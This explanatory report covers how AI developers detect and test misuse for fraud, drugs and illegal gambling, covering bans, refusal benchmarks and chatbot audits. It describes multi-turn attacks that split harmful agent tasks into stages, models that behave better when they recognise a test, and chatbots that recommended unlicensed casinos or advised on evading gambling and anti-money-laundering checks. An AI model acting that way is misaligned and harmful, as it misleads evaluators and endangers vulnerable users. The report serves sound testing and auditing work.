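OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of some of the operations they have shut down, many of which involve fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes the clearest case involving forged identities. A network that very likely operated from Cambodia used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to its targets. It also generated images of forged passports, legal notices and gambling platforms. Some members posed as representatives of gambling sites and offered fake winnings, while others posed as police and demanded fines. The network may have contacted hundreds of people. Its messages mentioned victims who lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify these losses.

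OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another Cambodia-based operation, a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia using both manual prompting and an automated chatbot. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) notes that accounts in the same set of cases posed as law firms and US officials. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes deceptive applications for IT jobs.

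In August 2025, Anthropic published case studies of a service for creating synthetic identities, a store for stolen card details and a romance scam bot. Its September 2026 report describes another criminal who used Claude while developing a shop for stolen payment-card records. Google also publishes threat reports. One from 2026, which Anthropic cites, deals with distillation, the copying of one model's abilities into another, which threatens AI developers more than consumers.

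These cases show that criminals use chatbots for fraud and forgery, but not how common this is, because the companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel. OpenAI's June 2026 threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, contains nothing on fraud, which doesn't mean that fraud had stopped. Investigators also tend to look for organised networks, so a person who asks where to buy pills is unlikely to become a case study, however many such people there are.

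The reports also leave out anyone the developer failed to catch. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian network after a tip from WhatsApp, so its own monitoring may not have found the network. Each company also sees only part of what a criminal does. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of operations that seemed to use several AI models. The dating-app studio used different companies' models for conversation, suggested replies and pictures. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that skilled attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid this monitoring.

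### Privacy

Monitoring an account over time requires the developer to keep some record of what the user wrote. A log of someone's questions about drugs, for example, could hurt them if an employer, a hacker or a court obtained it. People may also avoid asking whether two drugs are dangerous together if they know someone might read the conversation.

Governments can already request this material, and law enforcement requests may cover the content of conversations (Anthropic, 2026). A US agency can also ask Anthropic to preserve a user's data for 90 days, though the company says this request alone doesn't require it to hand anything over. For 2024, Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 US national security requests, covering between 0 and 99 accounts. These numbers are small but will probably grow as more people use chatbots and the police learn what the logs contain.

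Storing no conversations would better protect users' privacy, and some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores none of theirs. Criminals also benefit from these agreements. Anthropic found that a platform serving virologists in countries where Claude isn't available had used such an agreement to hide its customers' questions. Anthropic concluded that detecting dangerous biology research will require keeping at least some data.

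The case for retaining conversations is weaker for drugs and gambling than for biological weapons. A developer could reasonably delete ordinary conversations quickly, keep flagged ones for a fixed period and record which staff open them. Classifiers can still check every message as it arrives, because blocking a reply doesn't require a permanent record. The developer would lose some ability to notice patterns that emerge slowly in unflagged conversations, which is a real drawback when trying to detect a careful fraud network.

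### Mistaken bans

Developers publish little about how often they suspend the wrong people. The best available figures are Anthropic's totals for bans and appeals in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and the second half.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
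| July to December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

Anthropic overturned about 1 ban in 850 in the second half of the year, but most banned users never appealed, and some of them may have been innocent people who didn't know how or didn't expect an answer. If bans without an appeal were wrong as often as Anthropic found appealed bans to be, about 47,000 bans would have been mistaken, not just the 1,700 it overturned. That estimate is probably too high, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal and nobody appeals a ban on a throwaway account. Reviewers may have upheld some mistaken bans, though. The totals also aren't broken down by reason, so they don't show how many bans concerned drugs or fraud.

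No AI Lockout, an anonymous campaign by users, argues that a private appeal should get "a real review, a real reason, and a way back". A fraudster could use detailed reasons to work out what to change, but a developer can still name the rule and the approximate date of the conversation without describing how the classifier works. That would be enough for a suspended pharmacist to explain what happened. The developer should also let suspended users download their work, unless the work is itself the problem.

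A ban often achieves less than the developer hopes. After Anthropic banned the operator of the virology platform, the operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new accounts under new identities. Determined criminals can accept bans as a routine part of their work, but an honest user who loses years of saved work to a ban may be unable to replace it.

Even so, banning accounts can do a lot of good when a single operation harms many people. Closing the dating-app accounts interrupted a scheme that had reached 25,000 people in two weeks, and Anthropic passed its findings to the other AI companies whose models the studio used. A ban adds little when someone asks where to buy a sedative, because blocking the answer already prevents most of the harm the chatbot could do. A ban could also cut off a person who needs help.

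### Referral to police

Developers can pass a case to the police, but a conversation log is often weak evidence. It may be unclear from the log who was typing, and the user may never have carried out the plan it contains. Fraud networks tend to operate in one country and take money from people in others, so it can be unclear which police force should act. OpenAI shared information about the Cambodian network with "relevant authorities" but did not report any arrests or recovered money.

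The same case shows how a referral could harm trafficking victims. Some of the network's conversations mentioned debts, apparent detention and escape attempts, which suggested that criminals had trafficked some of the workers and forced them to run the scams. Other messages discussed the criminal charges those workers might face. A referral that listed only account names and fraudulent messages could lead the police to the victims instead of the organisers, so it should also include any signs of coercion.

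Warning other companies can be quicker than waiting for a criminal investigation, because a messaging service can close the accounts that contact victims and a bank can stop a payment. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform, which makes these warnings more useful. But if a warning is mistaken, an innocent person may lose accounts at several companies at once and have to appeal to each one separately.

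Unless the law requires a report, a developer should refer a case to the police only after a person has read the conversation and found a specific victim or a serious threat. Sending the police all 1,855 flags from the invented example would expose about 1,000 innocent people to suspicion, and officers would have to sort through the flags before they could help anyone.

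## Testing refusals before release

Monitoring finds misuse only after it has begun. Developers test for the same failures before release by sending the model requests they have written or collected and counting the bad replies. The result depends heavily on which requests they choose and how they combine the scores. In one test, a model scored almost 98 per cent overall but failed more than a quarter of the requests about illegal drugs.

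### Writing the requests

A tester works through the written policy one category at a time, trying both harmful and harmless requests. For prescription medicines, the harmful requests might include attempts to buy a sedative without a prescription, and the harmless ones a patient's question about how to check a pharmacy's licence. Pairs of similarly worded requests, which help in training, are also useful in testing.

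Anthropic writes test requests that are clearly harmful, clearly harmless, or ambiguous in context. Its 16 policy areas are too broad for a developer worried about illicit goods, who needs separate requests for medicines, controlled drugs, gambling, forged documents, fraud, counterfeits, protected wildlife and age-restricted goods.

Real conversations are a good source of test requests because they show how people ask, but they contain few examples of rare requests, such as those about ivory. Experts can write the rare ones, though slowly. Another model can write thousands in an hour, but it tends to repeat itself. Ma and colleagues had a model produce over 5,000 pieces of hateful text and found that few new topics appeared after about the first 3,000. When they supplied 100 topics from outside that set, the model wrote harmful text on every one. A tester who relies on machine-written requests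 may therefore stop finding new failures while many remain.

### How many requests and how many runs

A chatbot can answer the same request differently each time. If it gives an unsafe answer to a particular request one time in ten, testing that request once will miss the problem 90 per cent of the time, and testing it five times will miss it 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

Test results can also depend on the model's reasoning setting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the August update to ChatGPT, describes safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings available in the product, because these account for the vast majority of use. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners, gave unsafe answers more often with extended reasoning (2.65 per cent) than without it (1.67 per cent).

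The number of different requests limits how precise the result can be. If a share p of n replies is unsafe, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 400 requests and a failure rate of 5 per cent, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to half a point would take about 7,300 requests. A model that passes all n requests could still have a failure rate of up to about 3/n, so passing 300 requests does not rule out a rate of 1 per cent. Running each of 100 requests four times gives less precision than running 400 different requests, because the repeats do not test how the model responds to other requests.

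### Checking the grader against people

Another AI model usually grades the replies against the policy, and people should check a random sample of its verdicts. The sample has to include plenty of replies that the grader passed, because any unsafe replies it missed will be among those. Reviewers should grade the replies before they see the grader's verdicts.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents, compared two automated judges with human annotators, and both did well. The judge that looked for refusals had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.93 on 570 samples. The judge that decided whether an agent had completed a harmful step had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.94 on 260 samples.

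Testers can use these checks to correct the headline rate. If u is the true unsafe-answer rate, o the rate the grader reports, R its recall and F its false-alarm rate, then o = Ru + F(1 − u), which gives:

u = (o − F) / (R − F)

Suppose a grader marks 3 per cent of replies as unsafe, catches 80 per cent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the safe ones. The true rate is then about 2.5 per cent, and about a third of the flagged replies are harmless. This correction works only if the grader is equally accurate for every model. A grader that tends to pass polite, partial answers will make a model that writes many of them look safer than it is, so testers should repeat the human check for each new model.

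The grading rules also need to cover partial help. In its newest test of influence operations, Anthropic counts partial assistance towards a harmful goal as harmful. A similar rule would suit forgery, where the user may lack only a few details about a security feature.

### Reporting both rates

Mythos Preview refused only 0.06 per cent of harmless requests, the lowest rate of the three models that Anthropic compared, but it also had the highest rate of unsafe answers, at 2.16 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower rate of unsafe answers, at 0.73 per cent, but refused 0.71 per cent of harmless requests. Comparing only one of these rates would make one model look clearly better than the other.

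Tests of agents also need to measure both refusals of malicious tasks and success at legitimate ones. In Anthropic's tests of its coding agent, Mythos Preview refused 96.72 per cent of malicious tasks and succeeded at 92.75 per cent of harmless and dual-use ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused fewer malicious tasks, 80.94 per cent, but succeeded at 97.47 per cent of the others. For a shopping agent, the success rate would cover lawful purchases, such as a repeat order from a licensed pharmacy.

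Developers should report both rates for each category as well as overall. A model can refuse too many questions about medicines and too few about counterfeit goods, and an average of the two would hide both problems.

### OpenAI's production benchmarks

OpenAI tests its models on "production benchmarks", which are sets of real conversations that earlier models handled badly. It introduced them because its models were scoring so well on the older tests that the scores no longer distinguished the models, a problem known as saturation. The score is the share of replies that do not break OpenAI's policies, and OpenAI switches off its other safeguards for the test.

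The table gives scores for illicit behaviour and for age-restricted goods, services and dangerous challenges. The second test applies a stricter policy for users under 18.

| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.934 | 0.957 | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.901 | 0.913 | 0.967 | 0.959 |
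| Age-restricted goods and challenges (under 18) | not given | 0.705 | 0.725 | 0.865 |

In the nonviolent category, unsafe answers fell from 66 to 3 per 1,000 over the series, though the last drop, from 13 to 3, was not statistically significant. This test is now nearly saturated too, so OpenAI will need harder cases to detect further progress. It also gives only one figure for the whole category, which does not show whether the remaining failures involve drugs, fraud or forged documents.

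Models have much more room to improve on the test for minors. Even GPT-5.6 Sol broke the stricter policy in more than one in eight cases. OpenAI describes the rise from 0.725 to 0.865 as a gain but found no statistically significant differences in the under-18 tests. A difference that large would normally be significant with more than about 60 independent conversations, so the test set may be small.

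Because the cases are so hard, none of these figures reflects how models perform in ordinary use. They can also mislead when used to compare models. Suppose two models each fail on 10 per cent of requests, but on unrelated subjects. On a test built from the first model's failures, the second would score about 90 per cent and look much safer, although neither is safer overall.

A new model can also score worse in tests without giving more undesirable replies in real use. In OpenAI's simulated conversations about self-harm, the score fell from 0.967 for the June model to 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the company tried the new model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable replies. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring to find out why.

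OpenAI changes its policies, graders and test conversations over time, so scores from different reports are hard to compare. Every figure in the table therefore comes from the August report. Scores from OpenAI's September report on GPT-6 Astra cannot be added because that report uses a different main measure, the safe completion rate.

### Testing a voice assistant

People speak to a chatbot differently from how they type, so a model that is safe in text still needs separate tests for voice. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports two sets of tests for voice models released in July. The first used recordings that users had agreed to share and from which OpenAI had removed personal information. For the second, OpenAI generated difficult requests from its safety policies and converted them to speech.

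The table shows the scores for illicit behaviour. The older models ran ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, and the "mini" models are smaller versions.

| Source of requests | Older voice model | GPT-Live-1 | Older mini model | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Generated speech | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |

On generated speech, unsafe answers fell from 37 per cent to 3 per cent for both sizes of model. OpenAI built the set of real recordings around the older models' mistakes and aimed the generated set at areas where it expected existing models to do badly, so the older models' scores do not show how often they fail in everyday use. This also gave the new models an advantage. Still, a drop this large is hard to explain by selection alone, especially as the generated requests did not come from the older models' recorded failures.

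The two sets test different skills. Generated requests tend to state the danger clearly and can cover rare cases. Real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep pushing after a refusal. OpenAI notes that failures in real conversations can be subtler and less severe, and that a good score on generated speech may not carry over to real conversations. The smaller model, for example, scored 0.97 on generated speech but 0.94 on real recordings.

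GPT-Live can pass complex work to other OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested it with this feature switched on. Testers of any voice assistant should do the same, because a different model may have written part of the spoken reply.

### How an average hid failures on illegal drugs

Anthropic added a test category for illegal and controlled substances when it assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model failed to respond appropriately more than 25 per cent of the time there, compared with less than 5 per cent for Opus 4.6. Its overall score was still 97.84 per cent, 1.4 percentage points below that of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic attributes this difference almost entirely to the new category.

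Averaging across policy areas can hide such a large failure. Anthropic's later reports describe 16 policy areas, and if these count equally, a 25 per cent failure rate in one of them adds only about 1.6 percentage points to the overall rate. Mythos Preview's overall failure rate was 2.16 per cent, so the other 15 areas would have averaged about 0.6 per cent. Even a model that failed every request about drugs could score 93.75 per cent if it made no other mistakes.

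Anthropic also ran a harder test, but none of its requests involved illegal substances, and the results did not reveal the problem. Mythos Preview scored 99.14 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 99.19 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

Later models have improved unevenly. The table gives their overall scores when tested through the API without a system prompt, because the system prompt in Anthropic's own app prevents many of these failures.

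| Model | Overall score | What Anthropic reports about illegal substances |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 97.84% | Failed more than 25 per cent |
| Opus 4.7 | 97.43% | Weakest area on single harmful requests |
| Opus 4.8 | 97.98% | About 10 points better than Opus 4.7 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | One of two main reasons for a lower score than recent models |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | Main reason for a lower score than Opus 5 |

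A gain of 10 points in one of 16 equally weighted areas would raise the overall score by about 0.6 points. Opus 4.8's overall score rose by 0.55 points, so its scores in the other areas barely changed on average. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 more reliably declined to help with drug synthesis and high-risk dosing. It still tended to give specific advice on using a drug when it judged the person would take it anyway.

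Illegal substances accounted for most of the 1.67 points by which Fable 5.1 trailed Opus 5 in Anthropic's results. By the same calculation, if all categories are weighted equally, Fable 5.1 did at least 13 points worse than Opus 5 on drug requests. Anthropic publishes separate tables for child safety, self-harm and disordered eating, and a similar table for illegal substances would make such estimates unnecessary.

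### When the test itself changes

The overall scores in the table come from different reports, so small differences between them may reflect changes in the test. For the Opus 4.8 report, Anthropic replaced the model that graded the replies. The old grader tended to give very high or very low scores and might have passed moderate violations that the new one caught. Mythos Preview had not changed, but its score dropped from 97.84 to 97.23 per cent under the new grader, so its unsafe-answer rate appeared to rise by more than a quarter.

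A model's safety score can improve simply because the test changed. In July, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 gave unsafe answers to 1.49 per cent of harmful requests in the Claude app. By September, it reported 0.46 per cent for the same model and attributed such differences to routine updates to its tests. An outsider who compared a new model's September figure with Fable 5's July figure could conclude that the new model was safer when only the test had changed.

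Adding harder requests to a test can lower a model's score. When Anthropic added 12 malicious tasks to its coding-agent test for Mythos Preview, its older models scored lower because they did not consistently refuse new tasks about ransomware, which locks a victim's files for payment. Anthropic also switched to a newer model to play the user in long conversations, which made the simulated users more persuasive.

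Developers should improve their tests even if that makes results harder to compare, because keeping a poor grader also keeps its mistakes. To make comparisons fair, they can run old and new models through the same version of the test and publish both results. They can also keep a fixed set of test requests that they never use for training, and have the old and new graders mark the same replies.

### Agents and longer conversations

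Most of the scores so far come from single requests. Talokar and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by spreading a harmful task for an AI agent over many messages. They used 44 harmful tasks from a public collection called AgentHarm, each written in four ways, for a total of 176 test cases.

In the simplest version of the test, the agent received the whole request in one message. In the longer version, one AI model divided the harmful task into stages and another tried to get the agent to complete them, adapting after each refusal. Two more models judged whether the agent had refused or completed a stage. The attacker could try up to ten plans, with up to ten messages in each.

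The researchers scored what the agent did with its tools, for example whether it used the right ones in the right order. A score of 100 means it met every condition for completing the harmful task.

| Model | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 50.9 |

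Scores roughly doubled for three of the five models, and the ranking changed. Gemini 3 Flash looked the least safe with single messages but came third in longer conversations. A business that used a single-message test to choose between these models could easily have picked the wrong one.

Some of the increase probably comes from giving the attacker more attempts. In the longer test, Talokar and colleagues kept the best score from up to ten plans, while the single-message test gave the attacker much less chance to try again. The results therefore do not isolate the effect of longer conversations. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the figures are more useful as evidence about testing methods than as a guide to current products.

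The researchers also measured how quickly each model gave way. They added up D(1) through D(10), where D(s) is the share of cases in which the attacker has succeeded by plan s. Suppose an attacker eventually succeeds in half the cases against each of two models. If every success against the first model comes on the first plan, its total is 5. If every success against the second comes on the tenth plan, its total is 0.5. A developer who limits repeated attempts would stop many of the attacks on the second model but almost none on the first.

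Changing the language made less difference than earlier studies of chatbots had suggested. The researchers tested three of the models in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. Attackers succeeded sooner against Gemini 3 Flash in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, but took longer against Qwen3-Next in Hindi and Telugu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences. Each model was about as good at harmless tasks in every language, so poor language skills do not explain the result.

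A model's safeguards can be weakest in English. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on single requests, the model gave unsafe answers to 1.63 per cent of harmful requests in English and 0.29 per cent in Arabic. It also refused more harmless requests in Arabic, which suggests that it was more cautious in Arabic rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Developers need to test both harmful and harmless requests in each language they support.

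An agent can also cause harm without using its tools. When it was given no hints about which tools to use, GPT-5.1 completed every stage of the attacker's plan in 49.8 per cent of cases, but its average score for using the tools was 31.4. Talokar and colleagues explain that some models supplied what the attacker wanted from their own knowledge. A test that checked only purchases and clicks would miss an agent that refused to order a forged licence but explained how to make one.

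For illicit goods, a tester could build a mock web shop with an unlicensed pharmacy, a licensed one and a fake payment card. The test would record whether the agent recommends the unlicensed pharmacy, adds its products to the basket or pays, and whether it still completes a lawful order. The test involves no real money or goods, so the tester can let the agent finish the task. OpenAI's fraud tests for GPT-6 Astra also cover both an agent's actions and its text.

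Testers should also try the safeguards they plan to use. On Qwen3-Next, a short safety prompt reduced the score on harmful tasks by an average of 37 per cent, but it also reduced the score on harmless tasks by 6 per cent. OpenAI's moderation model reduced the harmful-task score by only 10 per cent but barely affected the harmless-task score. GPT-5.1 was safer at a high reasoning setting than with no reasoning, and safer still at a medium setting.

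### What the unsafe answers contain

An unsafe-answer rate counts a vague remark about forged documents the same as complete instructions for forging them. HarmProfile measures how bad the failures are. Ma and colleagues collected more than 80,000 harmful texts from 23 models by giving them technical tasks that looked routine, without jailbreaks.

Each model's texts received a score from 0 to 1. Half came from an automated scale of harmfulness, and half from how often a judge model found a text more harmful than one by a competing model. Overall scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.70, but individual models' scores varied much more between subjects. GLM-5.1 scored 0.91 for financial scams and 0.47 for dehumanising language, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.87 for helping with jailbreaks and 0.35 for copyright.

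These scores do not show how often a model refuses. A model that rarely gives an unsafe answer could still score highly if its few unsafe answers are detailed. Someone choosing a model for a shopping assistant would want to know both the score and the refusal rate, since a model that rarely gives fraud advice may still need a separate fraud classifier if that advice is very usable.

Ma and colleagues tested only nine of the 23 models on all 57 kinds of harm. They tested most models on one kind from each of 15 broad categories. Drugs, gambling and money laundering are in the same category, so most models were tested on at most one of them. The two halves of the score were only moderately correlated (0.41), and a different judge might rank the models differently.

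The researchers conclude that harmful content becomes more severe and more varied as models become more capable. Their evidence is stronger for variety, which correlated with general ability at 0.55. The correlation for severity was 0.35, which was not statistically significant with this number of models.

Developers can apply the same idea on a smaller scale by having experts read every unsafe answer from a test. For drugs, the experts could sort the answers into three groups: those that reveal nothing useful, those that give partial guidance, and those that give instructions someone could follow. If a new model has half as many failures but most of them are in the last group, it may be more dangerous than the model it replaces.

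### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic looks for this by examining activity inside the model as well as the text it writes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that such recognition appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. The figures were 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

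These transcripts came from broad audits of the models' behaviour, so the rate in simple refusal tests could be quite different. They also do not show that the recognition made the models behave better. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, it changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

When Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with being tested in Opus 4.6, an earlier model, it cooperated modestly more with misuse and harmful system prompts. The effect on other tests was limited. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model may be more likely to take part in misuse in real use than its tests suggest.

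Testers can make a model less likely to recognise a test by using requests that resemble real ones, with spelling mistakes, irrelevant details and earlier messages about other subjects. A request for forged documents that reads like an exam question is easy to recognise as a test. Where developers can suppress the model's internal signals that it is being tested, they should run the drug and fraud tests with and without suppression and publish the difference. After release, they can also grade a sample of real conversations, with privacy protections, and investigate any category in which the model does noticeably worse than it did in the test.

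## Auditing which sellers a released chatbot recommends

Tests before release don't cover everything users receive. Developers run many of them with filters or the usual system prompt switched off, and a seller can lose its licence after the test. An audit puts set questions to the released product and checks the answers, so it covers the model, its instructions, the pages it retrieves and any links the software adds. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), from McGill University in Canada, tested four consumer chatbots this way. Outsiders can run an audit without the developer's help, and journalists, universities and private companies have produced most of the evidence on whether chatbots recommend illegal sellers.

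### Choosing the questions

An audit should include both neutral questions and questions that seek an illegal seller, and report the results separately. Someone who asks for a casino with good bonuses may want a lawful site and not know how to recognise one, so answers to neutral questions like this show how often a chatbot misleads unsuspecting users. A request for a casino outside a self-exclusion scheme is a request for an unlicensed site, even if the user doesn't say so, and the answers show how often the chatbot helps users who want an illegal seller.

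The correct answers also differ. A chatbot can answer a neutral question by naming licensed casinos. But every lawful gambling site in Britain belongs to the Gamstop self-exclusion scheme, so any casino the chatbot recommends outside the scheme is unlicensed.

Even the choice between a product's generic and brand names can change the result. When Ashraf and colleagues asked Bing Chat in 2023 where to buy the stomach medicine omeprazole, 1 of 8 links led to an illegal pharmacy. When they used the brand name Prilosec, 6 of 11 did. An auditor who tested only the generic name would have thought Bing fairly safe for this medicine.

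Search logs, complaints to regulators and interviews with patients are good sources of realistic wording. The auditor should settle all the questions before seeing any answers, to avoid rewording a question until the chatbot makes a mistake. The published results should include the number of questions of each kind. The auditor can send the wordings that best elicit mistakes to the developer instead of publishing them.

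### Country, language and account

Gambling and pharmacy licences are valid only in certain places, so every audit question needs to be tied to a country. *Multifactor Quality and Safety Analysis of Semaglutide Products Sold by Online Sellers*, by Ashraf, Mackey and colleagues, reports a study of ordinary search results for a diabetes and weight-loss drug. The researchers set the location and IP address of their test computers to match each country, and deleted cookies, stored pages and search history before every search.

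Chatbots need a similar reset, because an earlier message can influence a later answer. For *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, researchers started a new conversation for each patient case, saved the reply and deleted the conversation before moving on. They used the standard settings. They could not always see exactly which model they were using, so they checked afterwards that the companies had released no relevant updates during the study. Auditors should record the date and time of every reply in case an update arrives partway through.

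The type of account can also affect which sellers a chatbot recommends, because free and paid plans may use different models. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) describes how the startup Product.ai tested free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. An audit of alcohol or tobacco sales would also need to compare adults' and teenagers' accounts, since OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it believes are under 18.

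### Repeating the questions

Product.ai asked every service each of its 220 questions five times. Repeating questions matters as much for recommendations as for refusals, because about half the suggested brands changed between runs in the Fractl experiment that ConsumerAffairs covered.

Repeats still add less precision than new questions do. The following formula shows how much less, by giving the number of independent answers that would be equally informative:

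effective number = nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of questions, k is the number of runs, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With 100 questions, five runs and a correlation of 0.5, the 500 answers give about as much information as 167 independent ones.

The extra runs also show whether a chatbot's failures are concentrated in particular questions. Suppose two chatbots each name an illegal seller in 10 per cent of answers. One does so every time in response to the same ten questions out of 100, and the other does so occasionally in response to any of them. The first chatbot's developer can look for what those ten questions have in common. The second chatbot's failures are harder to reproduce, and a user who asks again will often get a different seller.

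### Checking the sellers

The auditor lists every seller in the reply, including those in footnotes, product panels and links below the text. They look each one up in the official register for the user's country and label it "licensed here", "licensed only elsewhere", "unlicensed" or "unknown". Dropping the unknown sellers would make the audit's findings look more certain than they are.

Some sellers appear in no database. In the semaglutide study, two licensed pharmacists independently inspected every such pharmacy, then agreed on a verdict. They checked whether the site required a prescription, gave patients enough guidance and stated its address. Most importantly, they looked for a valid registration or certificate from a regulator.

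Illegal sellers' sites can disappear before an auditor checks them. Google's AI search tool recommended a semaglutide seller that had received a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration and later shut down. Ashraf and colleagues tried dead links several times, then classed those that never opened as not relevant. An auditor who waited a month to check the links could therefore record fewer illegal sellers than users had seen. Auditors can avoid this by looking up each seller on the day the chatbot recommends it and saving a copy of its page.

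### Recording warnings and recommendations separately

A chatbot can recommend a seller, mention it without comment or warn against it, and may do all three in one reply. The auditor should record which of these it did for each seller, separately from the licence check. It also helps to note whether the reply contains a general warning or refers the user to a source of help, such as a gambling charity.

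Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, kept separate records of this kind for legal advice. They tested 23 chatbot models from 2023 onwards and noted whether each refused or gave substantive advice, and whether it referred the user to a lawyer or legal aid organisation. Newer models did more of the work that courts reserve for lawyers and recommended lawyers less often in high-stakes matters. A single caution score would have combined these two changes, even though a developer could restore the referrals without bringing back the refusals.

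Bing Chat refused to help buy fentanyl but displayed a link to an illegal pharmacy, which makes its response harder to classify. An auditor who read only the text would count the response as a success. Separate records for the text and the links would capture both the refusal and the illegal seller.

### Using ordinary search as a baseline

An audit of a chatbot alone cannot show whether users would have been safer with a search engine. To compare the two, the auditor can enter the same questions into a search engine on the same day, from the same country, and check the first page of results against the same register. Search engines now often place an AI-written summary above their links, so the auditor has to record the summary separately.

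People also word searches differently from questions to a chatbot. Ashraf and colleagues cited this difference, and the large amount of existing research on ordinary search, as reasons for leaving ordinary search out of their 2023 study. An auditor can account for the difference by trying both wordings in both systems.

A comparison between a chatbot and a search engine depends on what the auditor counts. Suppose every seller that either system shows has a 10 per cent chance of being illegal. A page of ten links would contain at least one illegal seller 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a chatbot reply that named three sellers would do so 27 per cent of the time. The chatbot would look much safer, even though each seller it named was just as likely to be illegal. But a user might be more likely to follow one of three recommendations than one of ten links, so a full comparison would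 also need data on what people click.

### The casino investigation of March 2026

Peigné and Portocarrero carried out their casino investigation for the journalism organisation Investigate Europe. Over two weeks in ten European countries, reporters tested national-language versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, Meta AI, Claude and Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral AI. Three quarters of the replies recommended sites without a European licence.

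The reporters asked neutral questions, such as which casinos had the biggest bonuses, and questions that sought unlicensed sites, such as which casinos did not ask for proof of age. The article does not give the number of replies, and it gives only one combined rate, which is consistent with very different results for ordinary gamblers. If half the questions sought unlicensed sites and the chatbots recommended one every time, they must also have recommended one in response to 50 per cent of the neutral questions. If 70 per cent of the questions sought unlicensed sites, again with a recommendation every time, the rate for neutral questions would have been only about 17 per cent.

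Neutral questions produced some failures. ChatGPT listed ten blacklisted Greek casinos when asked for good bonuses and fast payouts, and Copilot recommended unlicensed casinos in Austria when asked a similar question. A user in either country could have ended up on an illegal site without looking for one.

Chatbots failed more consistently when asked for unlicensed sites. When reporters asked for casinos outside self-exclusion schemes or without identity checks, Grok, Meta AI and Gemini recommended unlicensed operators in every country. When asked directly for British sites outside Gamstop, all seven chatbots named some that could let a user get round the scheme.

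Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed operators, but it was also one of the seven chatbots that failed the Gamstop question. The article doesn't give separate rates for each chatbot, so it is unclear how far ahead of the others Claude was. Its result still suggests that a general-purpose chatbot can decline more of these requests than most of those tested did.

The headline figure may also understate how often illegal casinos were recommended. It counts sites "not licensed in Europe", which could leave out a casino that is licensed in one European country but takes bets illegally in another. An audit that checked each casino against the user's national register would count those too.

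The Guardian, one of Investigate Europe's partners, focused on Britain. According to eWeek's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds* (2026), the newspaper asked Copilot, Grok, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Gemini six questions about unlicensed casinos. All five could be led to recommend illegal operators, and some gave advice on avoiding checks meant to prevent money laundering or stop people gambling more than they could afford. Only Copilot and ChatGPT began any answers with a health warning, and only two of the five mentioned support for gambling addiction.

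All six of the Guardian's questions were about unlicensed casinos, so the test measured how chatbots respond to people looking for one, not the risk to someone who only wants to bet on a football match.

### How the companies replied

OpenAI told Investigate Europe that it trains ChatGPT to refuse requests that facilitate illicit behaviour, and that ChatGPT had done so in this case and offered "factual information and lawful alternatives". This is hard to reconcile with the list of blacklisted Greek casinos or the British sites outside Gamstop. OpenAI may have been referring to other replies, or may regard a list with a warning as factual information. An outsider could check which explanation was right if they had the saved replies and a separate record of each refusal, recommendation and warning.

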